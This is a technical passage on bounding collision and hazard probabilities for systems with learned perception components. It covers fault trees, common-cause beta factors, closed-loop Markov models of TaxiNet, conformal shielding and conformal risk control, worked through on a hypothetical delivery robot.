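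Multiplying failure rates understates the risk when components share a part. Suppose the detector fails in 1.8% of encounters, the backup in 0.41%, and a power supply that feeds both in 0.1%. If the engineers add the power supply's rate to each sensor's rate and multiply the results, they get 0.0097%. But one power failure disables both sensors, so the true figure is 0.107%, eleven times as high. Fault-tree software avoids this mistake by treating the power supply as one event that appears in two places.

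### When miscoverage can be a basic event

A coverage guarantee can supply the detector's probability only if it uses the same unit as the rest of the tree, refers to the same event, and bounds the miscoverage of the deployed detector.

Failure probabilities here are per encounter, so a per-frame miss rate must be converted first. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how much can go wrong in this conversion, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Standard aviation practice assigns failure probabilities only to hardware, but Pai adds insufficient performance of the learned sign detector as a basic event, with a probability limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation.

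The detector examines 12 images on each approach, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. If misses are independent and each has probability p,

P(failure) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 0.0002 at a p of about 12.4%. Pai rounds this down and requires the detector to miss at most 10% of images, which gives a failure probability of 0.00005.

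Successive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. A detector that missed every image on one approach in ten, and none on the others, would meet the 10% requirement but fail 500 times as often as the limit per taxi operation allows. Pai replies that the formula only sets requirements, and that engineers must verify them, including the limit per taxi operation, on realistic sequences. That is a fair answer, but it means the requirement per image adds little to safety. Checking that requirement with a 0.1% chance of error takes about 26,400 independent images, according to Pai's sample-size formula. Testing the limit per taxi operation directly, with the same chance of error, takes about 34,500 approaches without a failure. If independent images have to come from different approaches, checking the requirement per image instead saves less than a quarter of the approaches.

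The robot's engineers can avoid the conversion by calibrating on one frame per encounter, the last in which braking still prevents the collision. The miss rate on these frames is then the miss rate per encounter.

The event in the fault tree must also match the event that the component bound covers. An earlier safety assessment of the aircraft system treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working, which is how a learned detector usually fails. For the robot, "detector fails" has to include frames in which someone is present but the detector reports nobody.

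The encounters in the data also have to resemble those in service. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the usual rule that each kind of test case should be as likely in testing as in service. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo work out what engineers can still claim when the mix of cases differs between the two.

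The fault tree needs an upper confidence limit on the deployed detector's miscoverage rate, not the marginal guarantee stated in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Such limits are available even when an external constraint, such as the width of the pavement, fixes the size of the prediction sets. For this case, *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) derives a miscoverage estimate that holds with a stated probability over the calibration data. It warns against taking the estimate from the model's own probabilities, because these understate the error rate when the model is overconfident.

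### Combining confidence levels

For a component with pass-or-fail tests, the standard upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound. After x failures in n independent tests, it is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have had a chance of only δ. With no failures, that means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

upper limit = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

A tree with m basic events needs m such limits to hold at once. If the engineers compute each limit at confidence 1 − δ/m, each has at most a δ/m chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low is at most δ, even if the limits come from the same test runs. The result for the top event computed from these limits therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ.

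For 95% joint confidence across the robot's three basic events, each limit needs a confidence of 98.33%. If the three sets of tests were independent, 98.30% would be enough, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

| Basic event | Evidence | Upper limit per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | Threshold is the 990th smallest of 999 scores from last-chance frames | 0.018 |
| Backup fails | No failures in 1,000 encounters | 0.0041 |
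| Brakes fail | No failures in 1,000 stops | 0.0041 |

The detector's limit comes from the Beta distribution of its realised miscoverage. Nine of the 999 calibration scores lie above the threshold, and the limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for nine misses in 999 fresh tests.

If the two sensors fail independently of each other, the bound on the top event is

0.018 × 0.0041 + 0.0041 = 0.0042.

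Without independence, the two sensors could fail together as often as the better one fails alone. The bound is then

min(0.018, 0.0041) + 0.0041 = 0.0082.

Both figures are far above the one collision in 10,000 encounters that the robot's hazard claim allows. With independence, nearly all of the bound comes from the brakes. The brakes may be better than their bound suggests, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it. After 10,000 stops without a failure, the bounds would be 0.0005 with independence and 0.0045 without it.

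To reach one in 10,000, the engineers could allot half of that rate to the brakes and half to the sensors. The brakes would need about 82,000 failure-free stops, which a test rig can provide. The backup would need only about 1,500 encounters without a miss if the sensors fail independently, but about 82,000 if the engineers cannot assume independence. Testing the whole robot takes about 30,000 encounters, so without that assumption the fault tree requires more testing.

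### Averages at OR and AND gates

Engineers who have only marginal guarantees can still add the components' miscoverage bounds at an OR gate, because the union bound also holds for probabilities averaged over calibration sets. The sum bounds only that average, so the probability for the particular modules on the robot may be higher.

Averages cannot simply be multiplied at an AND gate. Write p₁ and p₂ for the realised miss rates of two detectors. Even if their misses are independent once both thresholds are fixed, the average rate of joint misses is

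average of p₁p₂ = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂.

If the engineers calibrate both detectors on the same encounters, an unusually easy set makes both thresholds too small. The two miss rates are then high together, so their covariance is positive.

With 999 calibration encounters and an average miss rate of 1% for each component, the correction is small. Even if the two realised rates were always equal, their product would average 0.00011, compared with 0.0001 from multiplying the averages. With 99 encounters it would average 0.0002, twice as much as multiplying the averages gives. Separate calibration sets remove the covariance. Upper limits also avoid the problem, because if p₁ and p₂ are both below their limits, their product is below the product of the limits.

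### Common causes and the beta factor

Multiplying at the AND gate also requires the sensors' failures to be independent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give an example in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. Two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles would both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time, but only if test results show that their failures are independent.

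Safety engineers usually allow for partial dependence with the beta factor. They divide each component's failures into independent ones and common-cause failures, which disable all the redundant components at once. The beta factor β is the common-cause share. In the tree, the AND gate becomes

(both sensors fail independently) OR (common cause).

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this as the model still used by default in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It reports typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. It calls 5% realistic, 20% poorly separated and 50% stressed.

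The table applies these values to the robot. The two sensors have different failure rates, so β here is a share of the backup's failures, since common failures cannot be more frequent than the backup's failures.

| β | Both sensors fail | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00007 | 0.0042 |
| 5% | 0.0003 | 0.0044 |
| 20% | 0.0009 | 0.0050 |
| 50% | 0.0021 | 0.0062 |
| 100% | 0.0041 | 0.0082 |

A β of only 5% makes a failure of both sensors about four times as likely. The probability of the top event hardly changes because the limit for the brakes is so high, but the difference would matter after more brake tests.

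These bounds hold with 95% confidence only if engineers know β or an upper limit for it, and β is hard to measure. A single β, like pairwise overlaps, does not determine how often three or more components fail together. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) uses a more detailed model, with a separate share for failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about these shares.

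When failure records are lacking, engineers estimate β by scoring the design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) does this for software in nuclear power plants. It groups components that share something through which a single cause could affect them all, gives each group its own β, and derives that β from attributes known to help prevent common cause failures.

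Little evidence supports this approach for learned components. The relevant attributes would include shared training data and conditions that are hard for every model, and there are no long failure records from which to set the scores. The β values typical of hardware also look far too low. When failures are rare, β is nearly equal to the correlation between two components' failures. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers whose failures had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74, which would put β above its value in the stressed scenario. A camera and a laser scanner may have a lower correlation, but the engineers would have to show this by counting joint misses.

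An assessor who has no such count may still have an opinion about independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts from the assessor's probability that the dependence between two channels is no worse than independence. As a rough example, suppose the assessor puts this at 90% and assumes complete overlap otherwise. With the limits above, both sensors then fail in 0.9 × 0.00007 + 0.1 × 0.0041 ≈ 0.0005 of encounters. Most of that comes from the 10% doubt about independence, so a better detector would barely improve the result.

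### Limits computed for the whole tree

Inserting a separate upper limit for each component is simple, but it makes the system bound looser than necessary. The calculation that doesn't assume independence uses a failure rate of 0.0041 for both the backup and the brakes. If both rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 tests would have been only about 0.03%.

In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derive an upper limit on the system's failure rate directly from failure-free tests of its components, for any arrangement of AND and OR gates. One way to obtain such a limit is to consider every combination of component failure rates that would give the tests at least a 5% chance of producing no failures. The highest system failure rate among these combinations is a 95% upper limit.

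For the robot, a collision requires the backup or the brakes to fail, whatever the detector does. With 1,000 failure-free tests of each, the combinations to consider satisfy

(1 − p_backup)¹⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − p_brakes)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.05,

so the two rates add up to at most about 0.0030. This is a 95% limit on the top event, against 0.0082 from the separate limits. It does not require the sensors to fail independently in service, only that the two series of tests are independent of each other. It is even lower than the 0.0042 obtained by assuming independence, because the engineers no longer have to divide the 5% chance of error among three limits.

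Assuming independence would not reduce the 0.0030 bound. Even under that assumption, the brakes alone could account for the whole failure rate, and 1,000 failure-free stops cannot rule out a brake failure rate of 0.0030 at 95% confidence. The engineers need more brake tests before either the detector or the independence assumption can lower the bound.

The method can also guide how to divide a testing budget. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), splitting the tests evenly between components is always best for symmetrical designs such as majority votes. The best split for asymmetric designs is harder to work out and can be uneven. If the robot's sensors do fail independently, for example, the brakes should get most of the tests because they have no backup.

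### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis describes the uncertainty in each failure rate with a probability distribution and carries these distributions up the tree. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of its illustrative examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect them. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively.

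Dividing failures by tests would give the best sensor a failure rate of zero. Werling and colleagues instead start from a uniform distribution over all rates from 0 to 1. After x failures in n tests, the average rate is

(x + 1) / (n + 2),

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, and if the sensors are independent, this has a probability of 0.000011. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as the 1,000 encounters.

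This reduction comes entirely from the independence assumption. If the misses overlapped in the worst possible way, the car could fail in 0.3% of encounters with the same three rates, about 270 times as often. Werling and colleagues justify assuming independence on the grounds that the car uses a camera, a laser scanner and radar, and they call the calculation a first analysis. They recommend modelling common causes explicitly where engineers can identify them.

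For the robot, the same formula gives average failure rates of 0.010 for the detector and 0.0010 each for the backup and the brakes. Assuming independence, the estimated probability of the top event is 0.0010. An assessor should not compare this directly with 0.0042, because it is an average over possible failure rates, whereas 0.0042 is a 95% confidence limit.

The starting distribution also matters. With no data, a uniform distribution gives each of two redundant sensors an average failure rate of 1/2. Multiplying these gives 1/4 for the pair, so the estimate includes a benefit from redundancy before anyone has tested the sensors. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this hidden optimism by using the least favourable starting distribution that fits the few beliefs an assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025)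 finds that, as failures accumulate, this method requires more failure-free tests per failure than a standard starting distribution does. In some cases, no amount of failure-free operation is enough after a single failure.

Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities, can also represent causes that a fault tree misses. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Together, these effects can cause a collision even if neither counts as a failure. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise argues that fault trees are too restrictive to model how perception faults spread through a system. The robot's fault tree avoids this problem only if each component's limit holds in the worst permitted conditions.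 For example, the robot would have to stop within 1.2 metres even on wet paving.

### Fuzzy fault trees

Sometimes the only source for a probability is an expert's estimate, such as that the brakes fail in "about 0.2%" of stops. A fuzzy number represents such an estimate by giving each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert considers 0.002 the best value and rules out anything below 0.001 or above 0.004. Membership then rises linearly from 0 at 0.001 to 1 at 0.002 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.004. The values with a membership of at least 0.5 run from 0.0015 to 0.003.

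Dang and colleagues prove that, because fault trees are coherent, software can calculate the fuzzy result by evaluating the tree twice at each level of membership, once with all the lower ends of these ranges and once with all the upper ends. If the sensors contribute 0.00007, the range for the robot's top event at level 0.5 is 0.0016 to 0.0031. On a benchmark of 125 trees averaging 239 nodes, the calculation with ten levels took less than three seconds per tree.

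The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are the expert's opinion. A membership of 0.5 is not a 50% probability, and the resulting range has no confidence level, so it cannot support a claim that requires 95% confidence. Fuzzy trees are more useful for finding which guesses matter before engineers decide what to test. Many applications lose this benefit because they convert each fuzzy number into a single value before evaluating the tree.

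Dang and colleagues also assume that all basic events are independent, arguing that the gates capture every dependence. But the gates capture only the dependences that the engineers have identified and drawn.

### Contracts for each situation

All of these methods give each component one failure rate, averaged over the conditions of its tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, instead keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. Each component has a contract, which states how likely each situation is and how reliably the component works in it. The estimates use subjective logic, a form of probability with an explicit share for ignorance. After r successes and s failures,

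belief = r / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

and the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides each new result among the candidates. A failure that happened in fog with 80% probability counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 elsewhere.

Herd and colleagues tested this on a detector for road scenes. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In clear daylight it also found 65%, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. For that situation, CUBICS gives an expected success rate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083, about 1,000 times the uncertainty when all situations are pooled. When they combined the estimates for each situation into one, the expected rate was still 65%, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of simple pooling.

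The expected rate is an average, so it should not go into a fault tree as an upper limit. For fog at dawn or dusk, it implies a miss rate of 75%, while the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 17 misses in 22 trials is about 91%. Each trial was also a single person in an image, at any distance, so the results do not give a miss rate per encounter. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats missing a distant, hidden person as just as serious as missing a nearby, clearly visible one.

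The division into situations could still improve a fault tree. The engineers could evaluate the tree separately for fog, rain and clear weather, then weight the results by how often encounters occur in each. This would account for fog as a common cause without a beta factor, although the sensors would still have to fail independently within each situation. Each situation would also need its own tests and its own share of the 5% chance of error. Herd and colleagues apply their contracts only to single components and leave combining them to future work. They also warn that each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so many will have hardly any data.

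## Computing the hazard probability from a model of the whole loop

A fault tree records whether each component fails during an encounter, but not when, and in a control loop the timing can decide the outcome. If a robot's detector misses a person in one frame and finds them in the next, the robot loses a tenth of a second, but if the detector misses them in five frames in a row, the robot may be too close to stop. Engineers can calculate how likely such sequences are by modeling the whole loop of camera, detector, planner and moving robot, one frame at a time.

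### From an error table to a hazard probability

The camera and the neural network are too complicated to model directly, so the method replaces both with a table. For every true state s and every estimate y, the table gives

T(s, y) = (test images with true state s and estimate y) / (test images with true state s).

The underlying table of counts is called a confusion matrix. The engineers then write simple models of the controller, which turns an estimate into a command, and of the dynamics, which turn a state and a command into the next state. Combined with the table, these form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one:

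P(s → s′) = sum of T(s, y) over all estimates y whose command takes the system from s to s′.

A probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm, uses this chain to compute the probability of reaching a hazard state. It calculates the probability instead of estimating it from random runs, so rare events need no extra simulation. The size of the table depends on the number of possible states and estimates, not on the size of the network.

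*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this to a simulated car on a road of 65 cells. If a pedestrian stands beside cell 57, the car must stop in cell 56, and if nobody is there, it must not stop in that cell. The paper states these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

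The classifier in their example recognises a pedestrian in 10 of 15 frames, and mistakes them for another object in 2 and for an empty pavement in 3. Suppose the car starts at its top speed of 10 cells per step and can slow by only one cell per step. To stop in time, it must slow down at every step. The first nine frames must therefore show a pedestrian or an object, since both make the car slow down, and the tenth must show a pedestrian:

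P(correct stop) = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

(The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.) A car whose classifier is right two thirds of the time therefore stops correctly 9% of the time. Tuning the classifier to recognise more pedestrians raises this figure, but also makes the car stop more often when nobody is there.

### Boeing's taxiing system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, used the method on an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. The researchers divided distance into five bands and heading into three, and tested the network on 11,108 images from Boeing. The results for heading were:

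| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 12°) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The study considered two hazards, leaving the taxiway and turning too far. In the model checker's notation, the questions are

P=?[F (|distance from the line| > 8 m)] and P=?[F (|heading| > 35°)],

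where F means "eventually".

The aircraft can turn too far if the network gets its heading wrong twice in a row. Suppose the aircraft points straight ahead, but the network estimates its heading as left, so the controller turns it right. The controller turns it back if the next estimate is correct, but a second estimate of "left" can lead to another right turn that takes the aircraft past 35°. According to the table, the two heading errors have a combined probability of 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. The network must also wrongly place the aircraft on the centre line after the first turn, or the controller would not turn right again. The model checker adds up the probabilities of all such paths.

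The researchers also added a run-time check, a set of rules that use the activity of neurons inside the network to detect likely errors. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of failures in a row. The model uses a new error table built only from images that passed.

The paper shows the hazard probabilities as curves and does not print their values. The extended version includes the model's code, and working through it by hand for a short run (a horizon of N = 4) gives approximately these figures:

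| Hazard | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turning too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The check roughly halves both probabilities. But the model gives each new image an independent 17.9% chance of failing, so three failures in a row have a probability of only 0.6%. If glare made the first image fail, it would probably make the next two fail as well, and the system would abort much more often than the model predicts.

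Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the hazard probabilities, to allow for error in the table. In the heading table, the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, so a model based on the raw counts gives that mistake a probability of zero, although the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.14%. As in a fault tree, all the limits must hold at once, so the permitted chance of error must be divided among them. The intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume that the images are independent draws from the conditions in service.

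### When errors persist from frame to frame

The Markov chain also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the true state. Suppose the delivery robot has five frames in which to detect a person and brake, and its detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses all five with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, a tenth of the robot's limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose the detector never detects 5% of people, perhaps because they wear dark clothes, and misses the others in 5.3% of frames. It still misses 10% of frames overall, but it misses all five in 5% of encounters, which is 500 times the limit.

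A table built from shuffled images is the same in both cases. The engineers could add memory to the model by measuring how often one miss follows another. In the second case, this happens 52.6% of the time, and the improved model gives

0.1 × 0.526⁴ = 0.8%.

This is still less than a sixth of the true figure, because a person the detector misses four times is almost certainly one it never detects. The engineers have to either count whole runs of misses in recorded encounters or give hard-to-detect people their own state and error table.

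Assuming that errors are independent across frames can also make a system look less safe than it is. If Badithela and colleagues' classifier gave a pedestrian the same label in every frame, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time instead of 9%, because stopping correctly requires a run of correct labels and a single correct label would last for the whole approach. Persistence makes a system less safe when an accident requires a run of errors.

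Run length also matters in simulations. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only until it was detected about 75% of the time, whereas the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Salay and colleagues therefore require a safety case to include a "linking expression", a formula that uses error rates per frame to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula may differ between conditions because precipitation, for example, can cause a series of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses their stopped-car scenario but counts every missed car in the relevant part of the image as hazardous. This avoids assumptions about runs but includes many misses that would do no harm.

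#### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested one source of persistence on the TaxiNet data. They built separate tables for bright and dark images and let the lighting last for at least 20 steps. For comparison, they also used a pooled table, which amounts to drawing the lighting anew at every step. These are the highest hazard probabilities over 40 steps if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

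| Lighting | Hazard probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled table hides an 18-fold difference in hazard probability between bright and dark taxiways, but its average is fairly accurate. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images, 53.87% on dark ones and 70% overall, which implies that about 57% of the images were dark. If the same proportion of runs were dark and lighting stayed constant within each run, the average hazard probability would be about 33%, close to the pooled 30.7%. The pooled figure would be much less accurate for an airport that operates mainly at night than for one whose lighting matches the dataset.

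Watson and colleagues still assume independent errors within each kind of lighting, so their test does not cover a worn centre line that confuses the network for ten frames in a row. They also warn that their models are too simple for the absolute probabilities to be reliable.

Their method can extend short runs to long ones. Suppose the engineers find a condition on the system's position such that any 20-step segment starting within it fails with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends within it. Then k segments fail with probability at most

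1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The researchers proved this for ε = 1% on bright taxiways. For any mixture of bright and dark taxiways, they needed ε = 30.6%, which allows an 84% chance of failure after five segments. A trip by the delivery robot has 50 such segments, so a limit of one collision in 100,000 trips requires an ε of about two in ten million.

### Intervals and worst cases

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces the single probabilities in the table with intervals. In its example, a car must brake for an obstacle, and the detector's error rate has an interval for each range of distances. The model checker can then search for the worst values within the intervals. The method also widens the intervals beyond what the sampling error requires. Some widening is necessary because a confidence interval from pooled images covers only the average error rate within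 a distance range, and the detector may do much worse at the far end of that range.

The researchers tested the method on this braking task in the driving simulator CARLA. However, intervals do not solve the problem of persistence, because the detector's miss rate for a person it never detects is 100%, which lies outside any narrow interval around 10%.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an error model from recorded runs of the system and derives a safety guarantee. It adds a step that checks the model against data from the place of deployment to assess whether the guarantee is valid there.

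Engineers can also analyze the loop without error probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows for TaxiNet's estimates being arbitrarily wrong and computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe whatever its true position. A monitor can check for these sequences while the aircraft moves, because it needs only the estimates. For a version with three distance bands, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and dynamics.

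The same analysis identifies harmless errors. If the aircraft is right of the line and points right, it stays safe when the network estimates that it is on the line and pointing right, but not when the network also estimates the heading as straight. Neither result depends on how errors cluster. The drawback is frequent interruptions. When the researchers combined the monitor with an error table, the probability that TaxiNet would violate the monitor's condition approached 100% as runs became longer.

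### Adding prediction sets to the model

A prediction set can simplify the error table. If the engineers calibrate separately for each true state, they need only one miscoverage limit per state instead of a probability for every possible mistake. They can then model every miss as leading to the worst available command. This is pessimistic because some misses are harmless, but the engineers do not need to know which wrong answers occur.

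Coverage does not replace the independence assumption. If miscoverage is 10%, the guarantee only limits the chance of five misses in a row to 10%, because the detector might miss one person in ten in every frame. Multiplying the five miss rates to get 0.00001 would require the 10% limit to hold in each frame regardless of what happened in earlier frames, which ordinary calibration does not guarantee. State-dependent conformal bounds calibrated on whole trajectories avoid this problem because they limit all the errors in a run together.

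In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) put prediction sets into a model of a taxiing system, using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They added a shield that blocks a command unless it is acceptable for every state in the prediction set. If every command is blocked, the robot is stuck and the run ends.

With 95% coverage, the robot failed less often and completed more runs than with a shield that used single estimates. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, it failed even less often but got stuck so frequently that it completed fewer runs than the baseline. Failures fell partly because a run that ends when the robot gets stuck cannot fail later. The study leaves open what the robot should do when stuck. The delivery robot would probably stop, which would again put a cyclist behind it at risk.

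These probabilities rest on little data. With 15 states, there are 32,767 possible non-empty prediction sets, and the model needs an estimate of how often each set occurs in each state. The researchers had 825 test images, about 55 per state. At 99.5% coverage, they would expect about four misses in total. Most states would then have no recorded misses, and the model would give misses in those states a probability of zero.

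Scarbro and colleagues do not derive a bound on the system's failure probability from coverage. They prove one only for perfect perception. If the shield permits commands with a risk of up to λ, the robot starts safely and it never gets stuck, its probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

For λ = 10%, the strictest setting the researchers tested, and 30 steps, this is 96%. For imperfect perception, even the single-step guarantee requires calibration images from the states that the shielded robot visits, but the researchers placed the robot at random. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave this to future work.

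*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) combines a shield with interval probabilities and a POMDP, a model of an agent that receives only uncertain observations of its state. The agent can combine successive observations into a belief about its state. The standard belief update assumes that observation errors are independent given the state, so if a detector repeated the same mistake five times, the agent would become more confident in it each time.

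## Calibrating the system-level loss directly

Fault trees and loop models calculate the robot's collision rate from numbers about its parts, and most steps in the calculation rely on assumptions that are hard to defend. The engineers can avoid these steps by running the whole robot on calibration trips, recording whether it hits anyone, and raising a single caution setting, λ, until collisions are rare enough.

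For the delivery robot, let λ be the extra distance in metres that the planner keeps from people. At the largest λ, the robot stays parked and cannot drive into anyone. The loss for a trip is 1 if the robot drives into a person and 0 otherwise. Like the maximum score per trip, this loss treats each trip as one example, but unlike that score, it does not count harmless misses. The loss also includes collisions caused by worn brakes or faulty planner software.

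The engineers judge each setting only on trips driven with that setting, so the calibration itself causes no closed-loop shift. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example of such a shift, in which the calibration policy is always safe, but a controller that uses the resulting margin can violate its safety guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from miscoverage to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as λ increases. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over n calibration trips. Their rule picks the smallest λ for which

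(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the trips are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next trip is then at most α. For collisions, B is 1 and the left side equals (collisions + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the engineers replay 199 trips in a simulator and want a limit of 1% per trip. The robot hits someone on five trips at λ = 0.2 metres, on one trip at 0.4 metres and on none at 0.6 metres. The left side is 6/200 = 3% at 0.2 metres and 2/200 = 1% at 0.4 metres, so the rule selects 0.4 metres.

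To see why the rule works, suppose the engineers also knew the next trip's loss at every setting. They could pick the smallest setting λ′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 trips is at most α. Under exchangeability, the next trip is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with its maximum, B, so it picks a setting at least as cautious as λ′. Since extra caution never raises the loss, the expected loss at that setting is also at most α.

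With no collisions, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 trips. A graded loss, such as impact speed on a scale from 0 to 1, requires the same minimum number of trips because B is still 1.

Like coverage, this guarantee is marginal, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook. That can be misleading for a hazard claim. Suppose the engineers consider only one driving setting, at which the robot hits someone on 2% of trips, and park the robot if they see any collision in 99 trips. The robot passes 13.5% of the time. The average loss over all calibrations is 0.135 × 2% = 0.27%, within the 1% limit, because it includes the calibrations after which the robot stays parked. But every robot that passes goes into service with a collision rate of 2%.

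### Limits that hold with stated confidence

A hazard claim needs a limit on the risk of the robot in service. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) compute an upper confidence limit on the risk at each setting λ. They choose the smallest λ for which this limit is below α both there and at every more cautious setting. The true risk at the chosen setting is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. For yes-or-no losses such as collisions, they recommend the exact binomial limit.

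Their proof requires that the overall risk never increase as the system becomes more cautious. This condition is weaker than the one for conformal risk control, because some trips may go worse at a more cautious setting as long as the overall collision rate does not increase.

Learn-then-test removes even this condition. In *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), the engineers choose a list of settings in advance and, for each one, test the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance of seeing results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. With no collisions in n independent trips it is

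p = (1 − α)ⁿ.

If the engineers tested ten settings at the 5% level, they would have up to ten chances to accept an unsafe one. The Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most δ divided by the number of settings. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The engineers test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the one they expect to be safest, and stop at the first p-value above δ. They can accept an unsafe setting only if they accept the first unsafe one in the order, and the probability of that is at most δ.

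With either correction, all the accepted settings meet the limit with confidence 1 − δ. The engineers can then use the same data to pick the fastest one.

The table shows how many trips without a collision each method needs. The last two columns assume 95% confidence.

| Limit per trip | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-test, fixed sequence | Learn-then-test, Bonferroni with ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
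| 1% | 99 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 53,000 |
| 0.001% (the robot's hazard claim) | 99,999 | about 300,000 | about 530,000 |

These are minimums. A single collision raises the second column's figure for a 1% limit from 299 trips to 473 with the exact binomial p-value, or to about 570 with the more general p-value in *Learn then Test*. The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true collision rate is 0.5%, it completes 299 trips without a collision only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate must be about 0.035% or lower.

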